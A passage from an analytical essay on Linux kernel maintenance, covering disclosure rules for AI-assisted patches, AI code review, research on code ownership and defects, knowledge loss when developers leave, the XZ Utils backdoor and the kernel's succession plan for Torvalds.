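At the Tokyo summit, Sasha Levin summarised what kernel developers had agreed about patches written with large language models. A person must answer for every patch, however it was written. Patches produced with no human involvement are unwelcome, and maintainers can refuse any AI-generated patch. Developers should also disclose in some way that they used these tools. Levin planned to add a rule to the documentation asking for an "Assisted-by" line that named the tool, but he did not plan to enforce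 it.

Ten months later, at the next summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers decided to drop the requirement for that line, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The headline slightly overstates the change, because maintainers still want to know how people created their patches, according to an LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They would like the information in the cover letter, an email that introduces a series of patches, and no longer in the permanent commit message.

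The developer Laurent Pinchart opposed the change. According to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026), he argued that some people will always hide their use of AI, but a project should still state what it expects of them. Torvalds answered that restrictions on AI made no more sense than a ban on text editors. He expected contributors to "understand what they are doing", whatever tools they used.

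Torvalds's standard is the right one for a project that depends on different people understanding different parts of the code, but maintainers have no direct way to check whether contributors meet it, since people can sign off patches they do not understand. Maintainers have to judge from the patch and the author's answers to questions about it, and some authors can now get an AI to draft those answers.

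The decision also makes Wheeler's argument harder to test. To compare knowledge of human-written and AI-written files, researchers need to know which are which, and the commit history will no longer show this. LPAR, which is hostile to the change, complains that nobody will be able to tell easily whether AI-generated code caused a defect. Researchers could recover some of the information by matching commits to cover letters in the mailing-list archives. The Assisted-by lines were never a complete record, because people could leave them out.

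Torvalds soon provided an example himself when, in October 2026, he posted ten patches to speed up the case where many processors read the same file at once. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had written the code, tests and first documentation and reviewed the result under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. Other reviewers then found a race condition, a bug that appears only when operations happen in a certain order, and raised concerns about how the patches affected the freeing of memory. Torvalds handed the work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same problem before. This is how the system's supporters say it should work. People examined the patches closely even though Torvalds had sent them, and someone with relevant experience took over, though a ten-patch series from a newcomer might not get as much attention.

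### Language models as reviewers

Torvalds thinks AI could also relieve the shortage of reviewers. At the Tokyo summit he said the kernel had so far seen little AI-written code, but that automated review would become essential once such code became common.

Several maintainers had already tried AI review. Alexei Starovoitov works at Meta and helps maintain BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small programs users load into it. He said that about 60% of the automated reviews at Meta were good and another 20% made some good points. Jens Axboe gave three people a five-line patch with a known bug, a test that was the wrong way round. None of them noticed it, but an AI tool did. This was only one patch, and people easily overlook a reversed test. The maintainers reported no figures for a different sort of review, deciding whether a new interface is a good idea.

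By autumn 2026, AI review had become routine in parts of the kernel. *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026) describes a review bot called Sashiko and a budget that Jakub Kicinski secured to use Meta's AI resources. Developers run several frontier models on each patch to filter out invented problems, presumably because different models are less likely to invent the same one.

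In Tokyo, some maintainers worried about relying on companies for AI tools. Shuah Khan noted that not everyone has equal access to the models. Jonathan Corbet recalled that the kernel's developers had abruptly lost access to BitKeeper, a commercial program they used before Git, and he expected AI companies to raise their prices. Torvalds replied that if the tools disappeared, the project would simply be back where it started. That is true only if people keep reviewing in the meantime. Starovoitov said that the BPF review service reviewed better than he did, and that a three-day failure of the service had "felt devastating".

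An automated review can find a bug without a second person learning the code. If an agent writes a patch, a bot reviews it and a maintainer approves it after a glance, the commit history looks healthy even though perhaps nobody understands the change. BPF partly makes up for this because its bot posts questions to the mailing list and developers answer them. Those answers may explain design decisions that the author would not otherwise have written down.

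AI-found bugs have so far had mixed effects on maintainers' workload. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* reports that BPF had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. A correct fix takes less of a maintainer's time than a bare report. Kernel Recipes (2026), a conference for kernel developers, summarised Kroah-Hartman's September talk on language models as "Don't panic", and he apparently showed ten bugs fixed in an hour of work, though someone still has to check each fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*, one reviewer gave up the role because there were too few people to handle a flood of poor AI-generated patches.

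Maintenance may be less secure in memory management than in drivers. Zhou and colleagues found that 28% of driver files had the status "Supported", meaning that someone is paid to maintain them, but no memory-management files did. They suggest that hardware companies have an obvious reason to pay for their own drivers, while few businesses see an opportunity in shared code.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

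The most useful figure would be the time between the first version of a patch and its acceptance or rejection, measured separately for each subsystem and year. The mailing-list archives contain the dates, and researchers already have methods for matching emails to commits. They would also need to count patches that nobody answered, because a subsystem whose maintainers ignore difficult patches would otherwise look fast. Vetter's main complaint would be much weaker if waiting times stayed flat as the kernel grew, and somewhat stronger if they lengthened mostly where one person applies every patch.

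A second figure would be the share of patches that enter each subsystem with no recorded review by anyone except the author. Vetter's numbers are almost ten years old. An update should separate reviews by people from those by bots, and reviews by colleagues from those by outsiders. To evaluate the Intel model, researchers could compare the driver before and after 2015 with similar drivers that kept a single maintainer.

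Neither figure measures code quality. Thomas Gleixner, a senior kernel maintainer, was as unimpressed by Vetter's statistics as Belloni was. Belloni (2018) quotes his proposal to measure the number of bugs per commit instead. Researchers would have to date each bug by the commit that introduced it. Otherwise a subsystem would seem to get worse whenever somebody ran a better AI bug-finder on its old code.

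## Whether code with many occasional contributors has more defects

Counting bugs, as Gleixner proposed, can also help test whether authorship measures reflect understanding. If people who barely know code tend to break it, defects should be most common in code that many people have each changed only once or twice. If defects are no more common there, either authorship is a poor guide to knowledge or people can change code safely without knowing it well.

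Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied code ownership in *Don't Touch My Code!* partly because managers can change who is responsible for a component, but can do little about its size. Managers can insist on one clear owner if that prevents many failures, or stop making everyone wait for one person if it prevents few.

### Minor contributors in Windows

Bird and colleagues studied Windows Vista and Windows 7. They treated each compiled file, such as a program, a shared library or a driver, as one component. For each component they calculated every developer's share of the changes since the previous release:

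share of developer d = changes by d to the component / all changes to the component

A developer who made more than 5% of the changes to a component was a major contributor, and anyone below that was a minor contributor. The component's "ownership" was the largest share of changes made by any one developer, so it measures authorship.

Suppose a component has had 200 changes. Ana made 120 of them, Ben made 60, and ten other people made 2 each. Ana has 60% and Ben 30%, so both are major contributors. The other ten have 1% each and are minor contributors. The component's ownership is 60%.

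Components with more minor contributors had more failures before and after release, and components with higher ownership had fewer. According to *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* (Foucault, Falleri and Blanc, 2014), these measures tracked pre-release failures better than code size and complexity did. Setting the threshold for a minor contributor anywhere between 2% and 10% gave similar results.

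Large, complex or frequently changed components might have both more failures and more contributors, so Bird and colleagues built a statistical model that predicted failures from a component's size, complexity and churn (the amount of code that had changed). They then added the ownership measures to see whether the predictions improved. According to the summary in *U Owns the Code That Changes and How Marginal Owners Resolve Issues* (Borg, Tornhill and Mones, 2023), the number of minor contributors was still strongly related to defects after these adjustments. When Bird and colleagues removed the minor contributors' changes from a model that predicts defects from contributions, its performance fell sharply.

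The minor contributors were not usually novices, since few Windows developers were minor contributors to every component they worked on. Software Archeology @ RIT's *Week 8 Status* (2015), from a project that reused the method, describes Bird and colleagues' finding that minor contributors to one component were major contributors to another connected to it by a dependency. For example, a developer responsible for printing might find a fault in a library that the printing code calls and fix it herself. She knows what her own component needs from the library but may not know what other components need from it. On this reading, the extra failures come from developers who understand only one side of a dependency.

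### Allowing for the size of the code

Open-source projects gave weaker results. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the analysis on seven Java projects, including the search library Lucene and three parts of the programming tool Eclipse. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the modules with the most minor contributors are also those with the most bugs, in exactly the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how much of the relationship would remain among modules of the same size:

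r(minor, bugs, given size) = (r_mb − r_ms × r_bs) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_bs²))

Here r_mb is the correlation between minor contributors and bugs, r_ms between minor contributors and size, and r_bs between bugs and size. If r_mb is 0.6 and the other two are both 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22. Most of the apparent effect of minor contributors would then be due to module size, because larger modules tend to have both more minor contributors and more bugs.

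The relationship with minor contributors was strongest when Foucault and colleagues grouped files into packages, Java's name for sets of related files, and counted changes from the project's whole history:

| Project | Size and bugs | Minor contributors and bugs | The same, allowing for size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse Equinox | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Eclipse JDT | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Eclipse PDE | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
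| Ant | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Camel | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| Log4J | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Lucene | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.24 |

In one study, allowing for module size cut the correlation between occasional contributors and defects by about 30% to 50% in five projects, but it remained statistically significant. The correlation vanished only in Ant. Log4J probably had too few packages to rule out chance. The study's conclusion that no relationship remained among modules of similar size is therefore too strong.

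A second study, *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects* (Foucault, Teyton and colleagues, 2015), had a different result. It covered seven other projects in six programming languages, including jQuery, Rails and Jenkins. Automatic bug counts miss many fixes and count some new features as fixes, so the researchers checked the commits by hand. The number of minor contributors and the number of bug fixes had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.80.

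In the seven projects that Foucault and colleagues (2015) studied, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and the total number of developers ranged from 0.90 to nearly 1, because between 50% and 79% of the developers were never more than minor contributors to anything. The figures therefore can't show whether bugs are associated with minor contributors in particular or with the number of developers overall. When the researchers combined all their measures in one model, the best predictor was always the number of lines, the number of changes or the number of developers. The top contributor's share added almost no predictive power in five of the seven projects.

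The Windows researchers had seen signs of this in an earlier report. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) compared Vista with Eclipse and the web browser Firefox. Ownership was most strongly related to failures in Vista, less strongly in Eclipse and least in Firefox. The researchers suggested that the more a project works in an open-source way, the more team size matters and the less ownership does. Three projects are too few to establish that, but the later open-source results fit it.

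### Binaries, packages and files

The results also depend on what researchers count as one piece of code. When Foucault and colleagues (2014) looked at single files instead of packages, the correlations between defects and the number of minor contributors fell to between 0.17 and 0.45, even before they allowed for size. The 5% threshold explains part of the drop. In a file with fewer than 20 changes, a single change is more than 5% of the total, so every contributor is a major one. Most files in the study had no minor contributors, so the number varied too little to track defects closely.

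Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, made this criticism and raised the threshold to 50% for their study of files and directories at Microsoft. They examined six releases of Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. For files, the correlation between the number of minor contributors and the number of bug fixes ranged from 0.26 to 0.50. For directories, the share of contributors who were minor correlated with bug fixes at 0.51 to 0.69. So the relationship is not limited to Windows or to its large compiled files.

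Greiler and colleagues also found that weakly owned files, in which nobody had made half of the changes, had on average six times as many bugs as other files. The comparison is somewhat unfair because only files with three or more changes can be weakly owned (with one or two changes, somebody must have made at least half), and every change can introduce a bug. Activity is probably not the whole explanation, though, because a model based only on how often each file had changed was much worse at identifying defective files than one based on ownership. The researchers did not adjust their file-level figures for file length.

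The result also depends on the period over which changes are counted. Foucault and colleagues (2014) found that Eclipse Equinox packages in which the top contributor had a larger share of the changes tended to have more bugs when they counted changes since the last release (a correlation of 0.60), but fewer when they counted the whole history (−0.49).

A study of a small company seems at first to contradict Bird and colleagues. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, which makes secure messaging software for doctors and dentists. The number of bugs in a file had an average correlation of 0.17 with its number of minor contributors and 0.68 with its number of major contributors.

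However, most of these projects had fewer than ten developers, and in a team that small almost anyone who works on a file passes the 5% threshold. Counting major contributors was therefore nearly the same as counting all developers, whose total number had an average correlation with bugs of 0.69. In the open-source projects, by contrast, almost everyone was a minor contributor. In both groups, files or modules that more people had changed had more bugs, and dividing contributors into major and minor added little. When Koana and colleagues raised the threshold to 50%, the average correlation for minor contributors rose to 0.47, but it varied widely between projects. One project had only six files, so its correlation means very little.

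### Commits, lines and reviews

Bird and colleagues counted changes, and Pilone and colleagues counted lines. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn (2024), in *Code Ownership*, compared the two methods on 25 releases of seven open-source Java projects. For each file, they measured each developer's share of the commits made during work on one release and share of the lines attributed by git blame.

The methods often identified different people. For at least half of the files in five of the seven projects, the methods had no developer in common. One reason is that between 19% and 67% of a project's files did not change during the work on a release. Such a file has no recent committers, but git blame still lists whoever wrote its lines years ago.

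Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn then trained models on one release to predict which files in the next would have defects. The models could use ownership by commits, ownership by lines and dozens of other measures, such as the length and complexity of the code. Ownership by commits was the most useful measure, and ownership by lines ranked sixth. Krüger and colleagues found that developers forget code they wrote long ago, which may explain the difference.

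Some of the ownership measure's success in predicting defects might also come from whether anyone had changed a file, rather than from who had. In a typical release, only about 2% of unchanged files had defects. If the models recorded the missing owner of such a file as a share of zero, the ownership figure could have distinguished unchanged files from the rest. Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn suggest that projects could reduce the risk of defects by keeping ownership by commits above 50%, but a measure can predict defects well even if changing it would prevent none of them.

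In *Ownership, Experience and Defects* (2011), Rahman and Devanbu studied who had written the fragments of code, rather than whole files, that later bug fixes had to change in four open-source projects. Foucault and colleagues (2015) cite the study in support of shared ownership, reporting that code implicated in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. Bird and colleagues instead call Rahman and Devanbu's findings similar to their own (opening page of their paper, reproduced in Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*).

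The two readings are partly compatible, because the same bug can support both. Someone who wrote all of a faulty ten-line fragment but hardly touched the rest of the file is the sole owner of the fragment and a minor contributor to the file.

*Revisiting Code Ownership and Its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) counts reviews as well as authorship, whereas Bird and colleagues counted only authorship. A developer who wrote 2% of a module's changes and reviewed 40% of the rest is a minor contributor by Bird's definition, although she has probably read more of the module than most of the people who wrote it. If lack of knowledge causes defects, her changes should be safer than those of someone who wrote 2% and reviewed nothing. A measure that groups the two developers together would then understate the risk of the second developer's changes.

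### Whether occasional contributors cause the defects

A correlation for whole modules does not show that the occasional contributors wrote the bugs. In the component with ten minor contributors, Ana could have introduced every bug. Several other factors could also give a module both many contributors and many bugs, even if the contributors do no harm.

Some code is difficult enough to have plenty of bugs whoever writes it, and so central that developers from all over a project need to change it. Bugs can also attract contributors, who come to fix them. Greiler and colleagues excluded bug fixes when they calculated ownership and found that this made little difference. The post-release failures that Bird and colleagues studied came after the changes they counted, but a component with a long record of trouble could have drawn in many people before the release and failed again after it. These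 studies also count only the bugs that people found or fixed. If more contributors means more people looking for bugs, a busy module may have a long list of fixed bugs and fewer left to find.

The evidence on Linux is open to the same doubts. Greiler and colleagues cite Meneely and Williams's finding that kernel files changed by more than nine developers were 16 times as likely to have a security vulnerability. A file with ten or more developers is probably longer and more central than most, and people searching for vulnerabilities have more reason to examine it.

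Borg and colleagues give some support to the idea that bad code comes first and occasional contributors follow. They examined 48,644 changes to files in 40 repositories belonging to 18 companies, and rated the files with a commercial tool made by their employer, CodeScene. People who had made only a small share of a file's earlier changes made most of the changes to poor-quality files, while good files also had many changes by dominant authors. Borg and colleagues say their data cannot show whether developers avoid becoming responsible for bad code or code goes bad because nobody is responsible for it. The tool also gives lower ratings to oversized classes and functions, so size may partly explain the result.

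They did find that outsiders took longer to change poor code. People who had made under 10% of a file's changes took 45% longer to make small changes to the worst files than to healthy ones. For large changes, they took 93% longer in the worst files than in files of middling quality. This is what one would expect if they had to work out code they didn't understand, but it doesn't show that they introduced more bugs.

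Greiler and colleagues interviewed engineers at Office, which discouraged strong ownership. The engineers worked on many different files, but they made sure that an expert in the area knew about and approved each change. They were not worried about files that many people changed by design, only when they learned that several people had been changing a file they thought belonged to someone. Both kinds of file look the same in the commit history, so counting contributors does not distinguish them. The researchers did not compare the number of bugs in the two, so the engineers' confidence in their experts is untested.

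A better study would trace each bug to the commit that introduced it. Researchers could then compare regular and occasional contributors on changes of similar size and purpose to the same file, so that the file's difficulty could not explain a difference. The comparison might still make occasional contributors look better than they are, since regular ones may keep the hardest work for themselves.

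A company could remove that problem with an experiment. It would randomly assign suitable tasks either to a developer who knows the module or to one who doesn't, and have an expert review a random half of the changes in each group. After a year or two, the researchers would count the bugs they could trace to each change. They would miss some bugs, such as forgotten checks, which have no faulty line to trace.

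If the outsiders introduced more bugs only when no expert reviewed their work, a project could safely accept expert-reviewed changes from many strangers. That would support the kernel's way of working, but only where maintainers have time to review changes. If the outsiders did no worse even without expert review, Bird's correlations would mostly reflect the kind of code that attracts many contributors.

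## What is lost when knowledgeable developers leave

When an expert leaves a project, she can no longer review other people's changes. Her successors can still read her code, but they may never learn why she chose its design or which simpler one she had already tried. Researchers call this turnover-induced knowledge loss, where turnover is the movement of developers into and out of a project.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss* (Rigby, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) adapts a method that banks use to estimate how much money they could lose in a bad period, and applies it to Google's Chrome browser and a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company.

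### Counting abandoned files

The method uses git blame to attribute each line of code to a developer in every quarter of a project's history. A developer counts as having left from the date of their last commit. The researchers exclude the most recent year because someone who has been inactive for a few months may come back. A file becomes abandoned when at least 90% of its lines are attributed to developers who have left, and the loss for each quarter is the number of files that became abandoned in that quarter.

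Suppose Ana wrote 92 lines of a 100-line file and Ben wrote 8. The file counts as abandoned from the day of Ana's last commit. If Ben later edits five of her lines, her share falls to 87% and the file counts as recovered, even if he only renamed a function.

The average quarterly loss at Avaya was 209 files, but two measures from banking show how much larger the losses were in bad quarters. Knowledge at risk, the loss that only the worst 5% of quarters reach, was 642 files. Expected shortfall, the average loss in those quarters, was 797 files, or 3.8 times the quarterly average. A manager who planned for average losses would be badly unprepared for some quarters.

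The exact size of those extremes is uncertain because the researchers had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome. Five per cent of eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so they estimated the worst cases from a curve fitted to the data.

### Simulated departures and the search for successors

Rigby and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if different people had left. For each quarter, they kept the actual division of lines between developers and randomly drew the same number of leavers as had actually left. They drew separately from the core developers, who had together done 80% of the work, and from everyone else. They repeated this 1,000 times. In a second simulation, they removed random groups of 1 to 200 people from the latest version.

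The real losses were generally smaller than the simulated ones, probably because people who have put a lot of work into a project are less likely to leave it. Rigby and colleagues concluded that simple truck factor estimates exaggerate the danger. A truck factor doesn't account for how likely people are to leave, and the prolific authors it counts first may be the least likely to go.

The researchers then tried to predict who would take over an abandoned file, using records of who had worked on it and on related files. They correctly named the person who later changed the file 48% of the time at Avaya and 34% of the time on Chrome. Having such successors reduced the expected loss by up to 15%.

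Most of the people who took over files already knew the project. Wilson (2021), reviewing *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, reports that 81% of them at Avaya and 54% at Chrome had at least a year's experience. This lends some support to delegation, since it suggests that a large project usually has someone who can step in. But Wilson has reservations about using file changes to measure knowledge, though he knows of no better measure.

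### Losses in Linux

*Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects* (Nassif and Robillard, 2017) applies its own version of the method to eight open-source projects, including Linux and Chromium. The table gives the quarterly losses, in files, for five of them.

| Project | Quarters | Average | Knowledge at risk | Expected shortfall | Shortfall divided by average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
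| Linux | 27 | 297 | 577 | 1,218 | 4.1 |
| Chromium | 22 | 268 | 682 | 700 | 2.6 |
| Kodi (media player) | 18 | 134 | 397 | 1,069 | 8.0 |
| GIMP (image editor) | 68 | 6 | 25 | 65 | 10.8 |
| GitLab (code hosting) | 9 | 9 | 16 | 17 | 1.9 |

The study counted about 35,000 files in the kernel, so the kernel lost under 1% of them in an average quarter and about 3.5% in a very bad one. The second figure is based on little data, because the worst 5% of 27 quarters is only one or two quarters. The study also excluded folders with names such as "include" and "lib", which in many projects hold code copied from elsewhere. In the kernel, these folders hold its own header files and shared routines, so the Linux figures omit code that much of the rest of the kernel depends on.

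Linux was the only project where real losses were about as large as simulated ones. Its heaviest contributors showed no sign of being more likely to stay, and Nassif and Robillard could not explain why. One possible reason is that many kernel developers work for companies and stop contributing when their employer drops a product or gives them other work, however attached they are to the code.

Abandoned files tended to stay abandoned. In seven of the eight projects, at least a quarter of them still existed and were still abandoned two years later, and in five projects more than half were. Some of these files probably contained finished code that needed no changes.

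The method assumes that only the last person to change a line understands it, which Nassif and Robillard admit is a strong assumption. A developer who stops writing code to become a full-time reviewer would count as having left, and their knowledge would count as lost. The kernel's 297 files a quarter are therefore best read as files whose authors have stopped writing code, though some may still work on the project.

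### Projects that lose all their core developers

A whole project can also lose its main developers. Avelino and colleagues (2019) studied 1,932 projects and found 315 whose truck factor developers had all gone at least a year without a commit. They counted a project as surviving if at least one new person later contributed enough to join its truck factor. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis on a much larger sample that included less popular projects.

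| | 2019 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived | 128 (41% of those) | 8,849 (27% of those) |
| Survivals that depended on one newcomer | 86% | 96% |

Smaller projects are more fragile, but this may not account for the whole jump from 16% to 90%, because the two studies defined leaving differently. The 2019 study counted developers as having left if their last commit came at least a year before the project's latest commit, which excluded projects where everyone stopped at once. The 2024 study counted anyone with no commits for a year, which apparently includes those projects.

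In their 2024 paper, Nourry and colleagues found that losing core developers is very common, and that 73% of the projects this happened to had not found a new core developer. The paper's title calls it a myth that such losses are a critical issue for open-source communities, but the data do not support the title. One could argue that open-source software as a whole has coped even though nearly every project loses core developers. Nourry and colleagues do not make that argument, and they call core developers vital to a project's longevity.

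Neither study shows how much harm the departures did. A small library may stop changing because it is finished or because its users have moved to something better, and both studies would count it as a project that did not survive. Some apparent departures were long breaks. When Avelino and colleagues tested their one-year limit, they found that about 18% of truck factor developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

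In a survey of 33 people who had taken over abandoned projects, most said they had known the project was at risk when they began contributing. Their main motive was that they used the software themselves. The main obstacles were lack of time and difficulty getting permission to change the repository, which the departed owner often still controlled.

The kernel as a whole is unlikely to lose all its core developers. Of the projects that lost all of theirs in the 2019 study, only two had a truck factor above four, and the highest was seven. A driver with one main author is much more like the small projects in these samples, except that other kernel maintainers can accept patches for it after the author leaves.

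### Whether departures lead to defects

Audris Mockus found in 2010 that code at Avaya was more likely to have customer-reported defects if people had recently left the organisation, according to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011). Newcomers made no apparent difference, perhaps because they started with simple tasks. But Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby note in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015) that Avaya was experimenting with outsourcing at the time and that layoffs were common. Layoffs can also demoralise the people who remain, so lost knowledge may not have caused all the extra defects.

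Foucault, Palyart and colleagues (2015), in *Impact of Developer Turnover on Quality in Open-Source Software*, got the opposite result. They divided five projects into modules and compared two consecutive six-month periods. Newcomers to a project were people active only in the second period, and leavers were people active only in the first. For each module, they added up the lines each group had changed and compared the totals with the number of bug fixes per line of code. Modules with more work by newcomers tended to have more bug fixes per line, while work by leavers had no clear relationship to bug fixes.

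The researchers concluded that turnover in and out of a project harms quality. However, in four of the five projects, modules where long-standing developers had been busy also had more bug fixes. Perhaps busy modules have more bugs, whoever works on them. The researchers tried to separate the effect of newcomers from module size and the number of developers, but their statistical models were too poor to use. They also warned that they did not know who had introduced the bugs.

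The result also depends on the software used to extract the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) reran the study with four other tools that read commit histories, using the same projects and the same hand-checked list of bug fixes. Data from only one of the four tools met their test for supporting the original conclusion, which was a clearly positive correlation with newcomers' work in at least three of the five projects.

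Their results for Jenkins, a program that automates building and testing software, show how much the tools differed. Each range probably contains the true correlation, and if a range includes zero, there may be no relationship.

| Tool | Newcomers' work and bug fixes | Leavers' work and bug fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Diggit (original) | 0.27 to 0.74 | −0.07 to 0.49 |
| Codeface | 0.02 to 0.55 | 0.40 to 0.88 |
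| git2net | −0.03 to 0.55 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| GrimoireLab | −0.10 to 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Kaiaulu | −0.11 to 0.55 | −0.02 to 0.55 |

The tools differ in small details, such as whether they read all branches of a repository or only the main one. Two of them identified Python files by the ".py" extension, so they missed most of the modules in Ansible, where many files lack it.

For newcomers, the results from Codeface and git2net differ less than the verdicts suggest. Codeface passed the test and git2net failed it because the bottom of the range for Jenkins was 0.02 with Codeface and −0.03 with git2net. Both ranges are consistent with a moderate relationship or almost none, because the projects have too few modules to give a more precise estimate.

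The figures for leavers are more relevant to lost knowledge. Foucault and colleagues found no clear relationship between leavers' work and bug fixes in any project. With each of the four other tools, the correlation was clearly positive in at least one project, and with three of them it was in at least two. The choice of tool may therefore partly explain the apparent contradiction with Mockus. Hoess and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and the correlations are too unstable to confirm Mockus's finding. But Foucault's 2015 study is no longer good evidence that departures are harmless in open source.

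### Kernel code that nobody answers for

The framebuffer layer, which draws text and simple graphics on the screen, was one of the parts of the kernel that Corbet found without an active maintainer in January 2021. Developers had recently removed the feature that let people scroll back through earlier console text, because nobody was maintaining it. According to Corbet, quite a few people still depended on the framebuffer code, but it was increasingly hard to integrate with the kernel's graphics drivers and few developers wanted to work on it.

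A second case was heterogeneous memory management, which lets a device such as a graphics processor use the same memory as an ordinary program. Its creator had worked hard to get it into the kernel and then appeared to have moved on.

Both areas were still active. In about a year, the framebuffer layer had received 402 commits and heterogeneous memory management had received 54. Various maintainers had merged these patches, some as a last resort. Many of the patches were probably routine updates to match changes elsewhere in the kernel, which a developer can make without knowing why the code works as it does. Under Rigby's method, such edits could make an abandoned file count as recovered.

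### XZ Utils

One dangerous handover in recent years involved XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone and unpaid. In 2022, people using unfamiliar names complained on the mailing list that he was too slow and pressed him to add another maintainer. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that someone called Jia Tan had been helping him and might take on a bigger role.

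Jia Tan had been sending useful patches since late 2021, and by spring 2023 could change the repository directly and was publishing releases. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a hidden backdoor, which on some systems would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the standard program for remote login. Much of the backdoor was disguised as test data, and a script needed to activate it was in the published release but not in the Git repository. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it a month later while investigating why logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Few systems had installed that version by then.

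Until the discovery, this would have looked like the usual way projects survive, with a newcomer taking over from an exhausted maintainer. A second active developer also makes a project look safer on any measure that counts authors. The people who told Avelino and colleagues how hard it was to get access to a repository had a fair complaint, but owners have good reason to hesitate to grant it.

The case is also awkward for Torvalds's account of trust. He expects newcomers to earn trust by sending good patches over a long period, and Jia Tan did that for more than two years. Such a record protects a project only if other people know the code well enough to keep checking, and XZ Utils had almost nobody except Collin. But Collin still knew the code, and after the discovery he came back, went through the repository and published a clean version in May 2024.

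### The plan for replacing Torvalds

The kernel also depends on one person for a key step, since Torvalds normally merges everything into the mainline himself. In January 2026, after a discussion at the Maintainers Summit, Dan Williams posted a plan for what should happen if Torvalds could no longer do this. Williams and Corbet (2026), in *Documentation*, describe it as a "plan for a plan", and the file containing it is called "conclave".

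The plan takes effect if those who run the main repository become unwilling or unable to continue, and cannot arrange a handover themselves. The organiser of the last Maintainers Summit then takes charge, with the chair of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board as a backup. (The foundation is a non-profit organisation that supports the kernel and employs Torvalds.)

- Within 72 hours, the organiser opens a discussion with everyone invited to the last summit. If there has been no summit for 15 months, the board chooses the participants.
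- These people and the board meet as soon as possible, online or in person. They can bring in other maintainers, and they consider how to manage the main repository from then on.
- Within two weeks, a representative tells the wider community what will happen next.

The plan names no successor. It requires the group to announce the next steps within the two weeks, but not to choose a successor by then. Williams and Corbet point out that more than 100 maintainers already run their own repositories and that others did Torvalds's job for the 4.19 release in 2018.

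This should be enough to keep patches moving, but it does not pass on what Torvalds knows, such as which pull requests need a close look and which maintainers tend to miss certain kinds of problems. Other senior maintainers have some of that knowledge, but nobody has measured how much.

### Telling lost activity from lost understanding

Commit histories show when people stop working on code, and most of these studies treat that as the moment when the project loses their knowledge. Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and found that the two often happen at different times. One man who retired left his contact details and offered to write down what his successors needed to know. Developers who had moved to another team could be easy to reach but unable to help because they had forgotten the code. At one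 company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month, and the developers forgot important details even though they stayed on the project.

When the knowledge was gone, the remaining developers could usually see what the code did but not whether it was meant to do that, so they could not tell whether behaviour a customer complained about was a bug. They searched old emails and bug reports, or ran the program step by step to work out its design. One developer spent three or four long days just finding the source of a problem. Robillard's interviews show that people can rebuild lost understanding, but counts of abandoned files do not include the effort this takes.

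If a subsystem loses only a developer's labour, patches will wait longer, but those that are merged should be as good as before, and another competent developer should clear the backlog fairly quickly. If it loses the developer's understanding of the code, patches may be merged as fast as ever while more of them cause regressions. Difficult bugs would take longer to fix, and mailing list questions about why the code works in a certain way would go unanswered. A new developer would not solve these problems until they had studied the code.

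Researchers could look for signs of lost knowledge in the kernel, where many bug fixes name the commit that introduced the bug. They would measure how often changes to a subsystem introduced bugs before and after its main author left. They would then compare the results with similar subsystems whose author stayed, allowing for the difficulty of the changes. The most useful comparison would be between authors who stopped writing code but kept answering questions and authors who disappeared completely, though the two groups look the same in the commit history. If bugs increased only after authors disappeared completely, the project had been relying on their understanding. If bugs increased equally in both groups, answering questions did not make up for the loss of the authors' own work on the code.

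## Whether communication among developers has to follow dependencies in the code

Even if a project keeps all its experts, they may not know how their parts of the program affect each other. Suppose a file system in the kernel locks some of its data and then requests more memory. Memory is short, so the memory-management code tries to free some by having the file system write old data to disk. The file system needs the locked data to do that, but it won't release the lock until it gets the memory, so both wait forever. Each maintainer could know their own code well and never see the problem, because it appears only when the two parts run together.

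The obvious way to catch such problems is for developers of connected parts to talk to each other. Researchers have tried to measure how often they do, and whether the software is worse when they don't.

### Conway's law

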